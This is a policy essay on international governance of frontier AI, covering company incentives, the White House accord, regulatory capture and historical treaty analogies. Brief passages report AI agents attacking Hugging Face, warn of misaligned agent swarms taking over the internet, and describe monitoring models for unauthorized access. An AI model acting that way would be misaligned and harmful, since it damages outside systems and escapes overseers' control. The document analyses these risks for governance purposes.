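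Middle powers also compete with one another to draft an international agreement on AI. In ten months they have produced the New Delhi Declaration, the Call for Control, the Paris Call and the plan for a Manchester Compact, each with a different sponsor. Five of the six countries behind the Paris Call had already signed the Call for Control, so some governments are willing to support more than one initiative. But Britain and India have endorsed neither. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) described the Call for Control as a promising sign that middle powers were building the networks they need, and urged Britain to help drive their coordination. Signing the Call for Control would be an easy way to start.

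A bloc without the US and China could still do some useful things. Its members could report AI incidents to one another, so that officials in London and Delhi heard about an attack on an Australian website the same day. They could pool their testers and ask developers the same questions. None of this would stop a company from training a dangerous model, but it would give these governments earlier warning and better evidence to take to Washington and Beijing. Most of what they knew about work inside the laboratories would still come from what a few American and Chinese companies chose to tell them.

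## What large AI companies want from international rules

The interests of companies that build frontier AI can differ from any country's when it comes to how the world governs it. Even if no country benefits from uncontrolled AI, a company might, because its owners collect the profits from an AI race while other people bear most of the damage.

### When a race pays a company but not a country

In the worked game, victory was worth 100 to a state, joint restraint 50 and disaster −400. Suppose the players are instead two companies with the same payoffs, except that disaster is worth −100 because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If both race, with a 15 per cent chance of disaster, each company can expect to gain 27.5, whereas each state expected to lose 17.5.

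Companies are also harder to restrain than states. When the chance of disaster was 12 per cent if only one side raced, states were in an assurance game, and a state that trusted its rival did best to hold back. At the same odds, companies would be in a prisoner's dilemma. A company would get 76 by racing alone and only 50 from joint restraint, so it would race even if it trusted its rival to hold back.

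Still, each company would prefer joint restraint, which is worth 50 to it, to the race, which is worth 27.5. Even a selfish company therefore has a reason to want rules, as long as they bind its competitors. That reason disappears if slower development is much less profitable. If joint restraint were worth only 25, the companies would rather race, while a state that got the same 25 would still prefer restraint.

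The interests of companies and countries are closest on preventing AI from killing everyone, because executives and shareholders would die too. They differ most over harm to people outside the company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Few companies could pay for that much damage, and if the company responsible went bankrupt, its victims would bear the rest of the cost.

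The rewards for speed are large. OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $70 billion in September, according to a headline in NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Chatham House cited industry estimates that the biggest cloud computing companies would invest $527 billion in 2026. If what they buy lasts five years, each month it sits idle wastes almost $9 billion. A slowdown in training wouldn't leave it all idle, since the same chips can run existing models for customers, but investors have put in money expecting growth. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI has been in talks about doing the same.

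Fear of liability can make a company want rules, because following an official standard lets it argue in court that it took reasonable care. This motive gives it no particular reason to want a strict standard. Liability has become a practical concern for AI companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, had opened an investigation into several of them. A White House task force is also considering how existing liability laws apply to them.

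Commercial incentives can favour safety as well as speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He found that after a few such messages, those companies became much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi objected that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race.

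### From an inspectorate to common standards

In May 2023, Sam Altman and two other OpenAI founders wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. They wanted it to inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict how companies used the most capable models. Less capable models would be exempt. Two months later, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the UN Security Council that big technology companies couldn't be trusted to guarantee the safety of their systems (Lederer, 2023, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*).

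OpenAI once proposed an inspectorate, but it now in effect proposes a standard-setter with an incident registry. When Altman briefed the Security Council on 23 September 2026, he called for international standards, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for governments and companies to share them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Mint's *AI safety crisis reaches UN* noted that OpenAI also wants the United States to lead the work on standards. The company may simply have adjusted to what the US government would tolerate. But it also earns far more than it did in 2023, so an inspector who delayed a model would cost it more.

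Altman came close to making the shared-interest argument. He told the Council that competing countries had sometimes "come together for shared interests and the collective good" when a powerful technology appeared, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Dario Amodei agreed that no company or nation could manage AI alone, and he asked for common tests and a ban on AI-designed biological weapons.

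Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued that cyberattacks may increasingly come from closed systems and that defences are more likely to use open tools, according to Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026). The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company defended itself with a Chinese model that had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones. A global body that restricted the publication of model weights would threaten Delangue's business, which hosts them, and might also deprive other victims of a useful defence.

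Yoshua Bengio told the same meeting that the race was "the product of choices" and that governments should not accept the companies' claim to be trapped in it (quoted in Yeni Şafak, *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*). Altman also denied that OpenAI was locked in a race, and said it had slowed down alone before and would do so again. But the two companies both released new models within days of their first calls for slower progress. Then on 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of another model over safety concerns (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The halt suggests that a company can stop by itself for a while, but nobody outside can hold it to a promise to "slow down as much as necessary".

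### Who wants to slow down

Amodei had proposed the slowdown in his essay of 12 September. By "pacing", he meant taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm it, while continuing to train new ones. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others.
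2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent them from coordinating.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, wrote that Amodei was "right" (Financial Express, *‘We must slow the pace’*, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. But Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, called the fears overblown (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wanted each laboratory to set its own pace.

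It is easy to find a commercial motive for each position:

| Company | Position on a coordinated slowdown | Commercial motive that might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | For | They lead, and a slowdown could preserve their lead |
| xAI | For | It is behind, and would gain time to catch up |
| Google | Broadly for | It has other large businesses and can afford to wait |
| Meta | Against | It is behind, and a limit might keep it there |
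| Nvidia | Against | It sells the chips |

But a motive that could explain either answer is weak evidence about why an executive gave one of them. xAI and Meta are both behind the leaders, and the table gives this as a reason for both Musk's support and Zuckerberg's opposition. Musk had also been warning about AI for years before xAI had anything to gain from a slowdown.

In November Amodei proposed American legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from entirely taking over the work of building its successors, and pacing of frontier development. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. So even the executive who has done most to promote a slowdown is not asking for a global body that could stop development.

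### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported Zuckerberg as saying that the company leaders had drafted a list of principles themselves. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Their absence from the accord matters because Microsoft and Amazon run many of the data centres on which other companies train and use AI.

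Each signatory promised four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they gain unauthorized access to other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and so will an independent external auditor. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

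Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it includes no penalties and doesn't settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit pointed out. It had no deadlines until the companies met officials on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. By 31 December, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an auditor and announced a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, it should have minimum internal standards and will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

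If the companies choose and pay their auditors, the auditors will have a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crash, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later failed. A global body could reduce this problem by assigning the auditors and paying them from a common fund.

The accord could help a global AI body or take its place. Companies that have already built internal controls and hired auditors would find international inspection less disruptive, and the text states that it may make sense to turn the accord's steps into law. But a company can cite the accord as proof that a law is unnecessary. The accord gives foreign governments no right to see the audit reports, and no Chinese company has signed it.

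### How companies shape the agenda

A government that wants to regulate frontier AI must first find out what the models can do, and it usually has to ask the companies. Trump's adviser Kratsios, arguing against a global regulator, told the Security Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." His point applies to national governments too. Chatham House found that regulators mostly rely on developers' own reports or on access that developers grant voluntarily. The annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute equals what the big cloud companies invest in roughly an hour and a half. A company can use this advantage without lying, by studying one danger thoroughly and publishing the results while leaving another unexamined. Officials then have evidence only about the first.

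Companies also pay lobbyists to explain the evidence to officials. Chatham House put the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels at $175 million in 2025, up by more than half in four years. In Washington, Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying in the same year, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each, according to federal disclosures. These figures cover lobbying on every subject, so they overstate spending on AI rules, but they leave out think-tank donations, advertising and dinners at the White House.

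Campaign spending is larger and more direct. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light regulation of AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards, so the industry is funding both sides. But opponents of a treaty have the easier task in the Senate, because they need only about half as many votes as supporters do.

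Once legislators pass a law, standards bodies often write the technical details. Volunteers do much of this work, and a company can more easily spare an engineer for two years of meetings than a charity can. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, found in 2025 that companies and consultancies supplied more than half the members of the European committee writing standards for the AI Act. Some of this industry presence is unavoidable, since the people who know how to test frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them. A global standard-setter would have the same difficulty. The meetings promised in the White House accord may also produce the first detailed standards for frontier AI, and international negotiators could then start from those.

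Companies can influence a government without asking for anything if enough voters own their shares. In late 2025, seven technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. If their shares fell by 20 per cent, the index would lose about 7 per cent. Rugaber and colleagues noted that AI investment had sped up the economy, lifted share prices and encouraged higher-income Americans to spend more. A president who agreed to an international limit on AI would therefore risk a market fall before anyone could see whether the limit had prevented a disaster.

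### Two charges against the companies

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this was the normal result of regulation, because an industry cares much more about its own rules than any member of the public does. Critics make two charges of this kind against AI companies: that they want international rules to shut out rivals, and that they invoke China to avoid such rules.

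#### Shutting out rivals

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies may use safety fears to lobby for an anti-competitive "moat". Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to use "regulatory monopolies" to hold China back.

This charge makes economic sense. If safety audits cost $70 million a year, they would take 0.1% of revenue from a company that earns $70 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $140 million. A limit on the speed of progress could also protect whoever is ahead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or America's lead. He presumably meant to reassure companies that restraint would not ruin them, but a competitor could reasonably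 read it as a plan to keep the leading companies ahead.

Amodei replied that Anthropic had long supported regulation even though this brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture, and had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Anthropic also accepted embedded evaluators before anyone required its rivals to. Amodei wants governments to impose the same requirement on them, but this doesn't prove a selfish motive, because a company that cared only about safety would also want its competitors bound, as the game with two companies shows.

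A better test of whether rules would shield large companies from competition is whether a small company with a safe model could comply. It could if the rules applied only above a high capability threshold and the global body paid for the audits. OpenAI's 2023 proposal included a threshold of this kind. The charge that incumbents want rules to keep out competitors would be much stronger if they lobbied for audits that only they could afford, or for a ban on publishing the weights of harmless models.

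The companies' current positions don't fit the regulatory capture argument well. Nvidia and Meta, two of the largest incumbents, oppose a coordinated slowdown, and OpenAI has stopped asking for the powerful agency that would best protect incumbents from competition. The leading companies also lack the control over Washington that capture would imply. Trump called the existential threat a "hoax" after Amodei's essay and criticised him by name, and the Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, as Roytburg recounted. If any companies have captured American policy on global AI rules, they are more likely to be the ones that oppose such rules altogether.

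#### Invoking China

There is more evidence for the charge about China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces how a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI in 2021 and 2022 became a concern about China. American policy then favoured helping American companies move towards human-level AI and slowing China with export controls. In March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI requested relief from state AI laws and stressed the need to stay ahead of China. OpenAI was asking to avoid domestic rules, but the need to stay ahead of China can also be used as an argument against a global body.

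In an essay on two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and credited export controls with helping to preserve their advantage in computing power. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants any slowdown in AI development to come with restrictions on chips and chip-making equipment for China, protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a cheaper model on a better one's answers).

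The companies reply that China is a real competitor and that unilateral restraint would give it the lead. This is a fair point, as the game between two states showed. Amodei has also praised the incident hotline that the two governments set up in September and asked the United States to pursue coordination with China, which he would not need to do if he were merely looking for an excuse.

The chief executives of Anthropic and Nvidia both appeal to the national interest when they discuss China, but their companies' business interests also influence what they say. Anthropic refuses to sell to Chinese-owned companies, so export controls on chips cost it little, and they hamper some of its competitors. Nvidia loses sales under the same controls, and Huang argues that America would do better to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips.

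Amodei's conditions make it harder to create a global body that includes China, because Beijing would have to accept limits on its AI while the United States continued to restrict its access to chips. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that a closed group of states would struggle to verify compliance or gain legitimacy, and that an AI-designed pathogen would threaten members and non-members alike. The companies that spent years telling Washington it had to beat China now face much the same argument from Trump, who gives it as a reason for refusing to slow down.

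### Chinese companies and the state

Chinese developers have many of the same incentives as American ones. They compete for customers, staff and investors, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund rather than a government laboratory. Many publish their models' weights, which helps them win foreign users without large sales teams. International limits on open models would therefore hurt these developers, as well as Hugging Face. Chinese developers would benefit if a global body led to looser chip controls.

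Chatham House calls China's AI laboratories state-directed. That is probably too simple a description of the private ones, but the state can stop any of them. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted a share sale worth more than $34 billion by the payments company Ant, two days before trading was due to start. Its founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised financial regulation in a speech. AI executives who remember this are unlikely to campaign publicly against Beijing's policies or for policies it hasn't adopted.

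The companies also influence the state. They advise ministries, and their engineers sit on the committees that write China's technical standards. Officials who want China to lead in AI have to listen to the people building it. As in the United States, those people know more about the models than the officials do, but outsiders see less of the argument between them because China has no equivalent of the American lobbying disclosures.

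Chinese companies have signed safety promises when their government had no objection. Zhipu joined Western developers in signing voluntary commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments that December. Like the White House accord, these promises carried no penalties. DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Moonshot, were also invited to make statements at the Security Council meeting in September, but accounts of the session quote no Chinese executive.

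If Beijing decided to join a global body, its companies would probably cooperate more readily than American ones, which could sue their government or fund its opponents. But foreign inspectors would find it harder to treat Chinese companies' statements as independent evidence. American executives can press for international rules that their president opposes, as Altman and Amodei did at the UN. A Chinese executive who wanted the same would probably have to ask in private, so the silence of Chinese companies is weak evidence of how much their engineers worry.

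## When rivals have joined common bodies before

Rival governments have often agreed that something threatened them all, but they have joined a common body to deal with it much less often. Atomic bombs, the thinning ozone layer and germ weapons all gave states a shared reason to fear the worst outcome. Their responses depended heavily on how much each would have to give up and what it could gain or lose by staying out.

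### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for atomic energy to a new UN commission. His speech, reprinted by Atomic Archive as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic plant in the world and inspect the rest. The authority would also do its own research, so that its inspectors knew at least as much as the people they inspected. Once the system was working, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of those it had.

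Five days later, Andrei Gromyko proposed much the same steps for the Soviet Union, but in the opposite order. States would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, and then set up a system to check on each other.

*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, explained that one side would be exposed in the meantime whether disarmament or international controls came first. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept a large army, so American officials saw the bomb as their main defence. President Truman told Baruch not to "throw away our gun" until nobody else could arm. But under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory to a survey of its uranium while the United States kept its bombs. American planners had left the negotiators to decide when that period would end, but they never set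 a date.

Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, thought this unfair. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards, which were what Americans didn't know about its atomic science and what they didn't know about its uranium. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts his complaint that the plan asked Moscow to reveal both before Washington decided whether to continue.

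Negotiators usually handle such a problem by splitting the exchange into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other stops. That would have worked badly here, because a country could rebuild the bombs it had dismantled, but its rival would still know where its mines and laboratories were. A deal that gave China more American chips in return for opening its AI laboratories would have the same flaw, because China could not take back what the inspectors had learned if the United States stopped the shipments.

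The other quarrel was over the veto. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no permanent member of the Security Council able to block it. Gromyko refused. The United States had insisted on a veto when the UN was founded because it would not let other countries order American troops into action. The Soviet Union, which usually lost votes at the UN, had even more reason to value one.

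Wallace and others pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty and built bombs, the rest could go to war with it with or without a Security Council vote. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was essential, which made it hard for him to back down. In 1947 the Soviet Union suggested that the control body might take some decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases", but American negotiators did not explore which cases those were.

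Even so, the United States and the Soviet Union probably could not have reached a deal. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from Stalin's files in which he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946. But he had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said much later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan, because the Soviet Union would have seen any inspection thorough enough to satisfy the United States as a threat to its survival.

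The UN commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect, because the Soviet Union could veto the proposals in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. American estimates of how long it would need to build one had ranged from 5 to 25 years.

Mistrust alone does not explain the failure, because the people who made the decisions were far less alarmed than the scientists. Most American officials looked no more than a decade ahead and expected to keep their lead for that long. Stalin does not appear to have been very frightened of either the bomb or an arms race. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not bring governments to agreement in 1946, which is a reason to doubt that a disaster would lead them to agree on AI, as some people expect.

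### The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

President Eisenhower asked for much less in December 1953. He proposed an agency that would collect some nuclear material from states and pass it on for peaceful uses. It would not own anyone's power stations, and the two superpowers would keep their bombs.

The Soviet Union was sceptical at first, but it joined the talks because it didn't want the United States to dominate civilian atomic energy. Fischer notes in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that, at Soviet request, the agency's founding statute sends questions of international security to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had the veto that Baruch had tried to avoid.

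India led the resistance to inspections. It wanted to settle them case by case and to exempt natural uranium, which it planned to use in a reactor called CIRUS. Other developing countries feared what *The Cold War, the developing world*, a history of the negotiations, calls "atomic colonialism". Like India, France wanted uranium exempted. It still resented American efforts to keep it from getting the bomb.

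India lost most of the argument about inspections but gained a lasting role in running the agency. Its delegates devised the formula for the governing board, which reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology and for the most advanced country in each region that has none of these. In South Asia, that was India. The agency also gave poorer members training, equipment and visiting experts, worth about $60 million a year by the mid-1990s. All 82 states at the 1956 conference that settled the statute supported it, according to Bechhoefer and Stein's *Atoms for Peace* (1957).

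The rivals that joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 agreed to very little. For its first several years the agency had "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard", as Fischer put it. It became important only after a series of alarming events. France tested a bomb in 1960, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 persuaded the superpowers to look for common ground, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 gave the agency a larger role in reactor safety, and the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 led to stricter inspections.

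Fischer noticed that countries with advanced nuclear industries kept the IAEA at a distance when all was well and gave it more to do when things went badly. This is a good reason to found a weak AI body now, since governments could strengthen it quickly after an accident. But the IAEA took over a decade to get wide inspection powers through a treaty, and an AI body may not have that long.

#### An unequal bargain

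Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections keep the right to civilian nuclear technology in return. All members also promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a strong belief in the danger of nuclear weapons led states to accept inspections they might otherwise have found too expensive or intrusive. That is partly right, but the United States and the Soviet Union, the two countries most able to start a nuclear war, had to accept almost no inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which mainly restrained other countries. The Soviet Union particularly wanted to keep the bomb away from West Germany, and the United States wanted fewer nuclear powers to worry about. Their combined arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s. Several of the countries that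 gave up the most, including West Germany and Japan, could do so because American forces protected them.

So the treaty is better evidence that two leading powers can agree to limit other countries than that they can agree to limit themselves. The United States and China might find a similar agreement on AI attractive.

India refused the treaty because it thought the terms were discriminatory and because it was worried about its security. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb two years later, and neither superpower offered India a guarantee it trusted. The device India exploded in 1974 used plutonium from CIRUS, the reactor whose fuel it had tried to exempt in 1956.

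The countries that sell nuclear technology responded by tightening their export rules. In 2008, at American urging, they made an exception for India, which had gone 40 years without signing the treaty. India gained much of the civilian trade that they otherwise reserved for countries under full inspection. A country as important as India may reasonably expect the terms to improve if it holds out.

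Even after joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country may leave at three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI treaty, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

### The Montreal Protocol

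Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The damage would reach every country, no matter who had released the gas.

The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but the European Community resisted deeper cuts for years, partly because Britain and France wanted to protect their chemical companies. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following year DuPont, an American company and the world's largest CFC producer, announced its support for international limits. It said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American producers also worried that Congress would restrict them and leave their European competitors alone.

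Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, which required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out.

#### What the United States expected to gain

In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency published estimates of the costs and benefits in 1985 dollars. Most of the estimated benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths.

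| | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many countries follow the protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | $3,554 billion |
| The US makes the same cuts alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | $1,352 billion |

The second row matters more because it shows that the United States could expect about $65 of benefit for every dollar it spent, even if no other country acted. In the worked game, a state was in this position only when the danger was so great that holding back was its best choice whatever its rival did. The United States was therefore not tempted to free-ride, and we can infer little from its signature about what it would do in a prisoner's dilemma.

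Other countries were more tempted to stay out of the Montreal Protocol. A poor country that wanted cheap refrigerators could let rich ones repair the ozone layer and perhaps take over their CFC factories. The economist Scott Barrett explained in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the protocol dealt with this by requiring members to stop trading CFCs, and later some products containing them, with countries that hadn't joined.

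Suppose there are 100 identical countries, and joining costs each of them 2 more than it gains from its own cuts. Members don't trade the restricted goods with outsiders, and each lost trading partner costs a country 0.05. If 30 others have joined, an outsider loses 1.5 by staying out, but joining would cost it 2 plus 3.45 in lost trade with the remaining 69, so it stays out. If 70 others have joined, staying out costs 3.5, while joining costs 3.45, made up of the same 2 plus 1.45 in lost trade with the remaining 29. From that point on, each new member gives the rest more reason to join.

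Trade restrictions therefore do little for a treaty until it has many members. The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, which helped it gain enough members to make joining attractive. Barrett also thought the threat to restrict trade was believable because members had their own reason to carry it out. If they had kept buying from countries outside the treaty, production would have moved to those countries.

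India and China still had not joined. They had more than a third of the world's people but few refrigerators, and had done little of the damage. In 1990, after the United States dropped its initial opposition, members agreed to create a fund to pay for poorer countries to switch to substitutes. The fund began with $160 million for three years and would grow to $240 million if the two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Poorer countries also got ten extra years to comply.

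The arrangement has lasted, although the protocol has no inspectors. Governments report their own figures, and scientists measure the gases in the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others then traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the authorities took action. Monitoring stations could not detect a secret AI training run, because it releases no telltale gas that spreads across borders.

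### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. It has no inspectors, and the main rivals joined within a few years.

Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons alone in the late 1960s. The Soviet Union refused at first because it wanted to ban chemical weapons at the same time. In November 1969 President Nixon gave up American biological weapons without waiting for a treaty. His advisers thought them unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. They also saw no sense in advertising a weapon that poorer countries might one day afford. In March 1971 the Soviet Union agreed to deal with biological weapons separately, and the two countries soon agreed on a common text.

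The United States gave up little by joining the Biological Weapons Convention, and the treaty intrudes little on its members. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. France stayed out until 1984, partly because it thought a ban that nobody could check was worth little.

France had a point, because within about two years of signing, the Soviet Union had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that did secret weapons work. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes an effort that grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth within a year but could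 not prove it. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after one of its leading scientists defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility for the leak in 1992.

Some of the scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If they were sincere, the assurance game failed because one side had stopped and the other could not or would not believe it. Inspections might have corrected the mistake, though they might not have swayed generals who wanted the weapons anyway.

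Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent the late 1990s negotiating an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would miss determined cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defensive research. More than 180 states now belong to the convention. Advocates of a global AI body should be careful about treating a large membership as evidence of compliance, because a government can sign a ban while it is starting to build what the ban covers.

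### Helping a rival without a treaty

A state can sometimes make a rival safer without an agreement. For example, Americans told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described American precautions against unauthorised use in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them.

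American advice to the Soviet Union on missile locks was almost purely a matter of shared interest. A lock could stop a Soviet colonel from destroying American cities by launching a missile without orders, and it would not make the missile more useful in a planned attack. The United States did not need to verify that the Soviet Union followed the advice, because it lost almost nothing if the Soviets ignored it. It is hard to say how much Soviet engineers learned from the advice.

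Sharing equipment was more sensitive than sharing ideas. After 2001 the United States spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons, but it did not share the locks used on its own. Pakistani officials also worried that American hardware might contain a hidden switch that would disable their weapons.

Some AI safety research resembles the lock, such as a better way to keep an agent inside its test environment, but much of it doesn't. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, with safety as one of its aims. The method later helped turn language models into ChatGPT. A government that shared a discovery like that might make its rival's AI both safer and more competitive.

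### The cases compared

| Case | Shared danger | Private cost | Verification | Reward | Penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Atomic war | The American monopoly, Soviet secrecy and a future Soviet bomb | International ownership and inspection | Civilian atomic energy | Punishment that nobody could veto | No agreement |
| IAEA and Non-Proliferation Treaty | Spread of nuclear weapons | Small for states with the bomb, larger for the rest | Inspectors, mainly in states without the bomb | Civilian technology and help | Report to the Security Council, export controls | Nearly all states joined, and nine now have the bomb |
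| Montreal Protocol | Loss of ozone | Small once substitutes existed | National reports and air measurements | A fund and extra time for poorer states | Loss of trade | Every state joined, and CFC use almost ended |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Germ warfare | Small for the US, larger for the Soviet Union | None | Little beyond others' promises | Complaint to the Security Council | Wide membership and a huge Soviet violation |
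| Sharing of nuclear locks | Unauthorised launch | Almost none | None needed | A safer rival | None | Ideas passed on, effect uncertain |

None of these agreements required two rivals to give up something that both believed might decide a war between them. The Baruch Plan would have, and it failed. It was only one attempt, as Zaidi and Dafoe stress, and a different US president or Soviet leader might have produced another result. But a cap on frontier AI would resemble the Baruch Plan more than any of the successful agreements, while an incident registry or a scientific panel would be much closer to the IAEA of 1957.

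### How well the comparison fits AI

#### Private companies build it

International agreements have covered private companies before. The Montreal Protocol bound states, which passed laws that bound their manufacturers, and IAEA inspectors visit privately owned power stations. Both examples bear on an objection that critics of an "IAEA for AI" often raise, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the debate. They point out that governments owned and paid for nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private companies lead in AI.

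The CFC and AI cases differ mainly in how much compliance costs the companies. CFCs brought in about 2 per cent of DuPont's sales, and the company hoped to sell the substitutes. OpenAI and Anthropic get nearly all their income from their AI models. They might accept an auditor as readily as DuPont accepted a phase-out, but a limit on what their models can do would threaten their whole business.

#### The benefits and dangers come from the same product

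CFCs could be replaced because a refrigerator with a different coolant was just as good for the people using it. AI is harder to replace, because the ability that lets a model find a flaw in a hospital's software also lets it attack the hospital. Small specialised models could do some of the work, but customers pay for the general ones.

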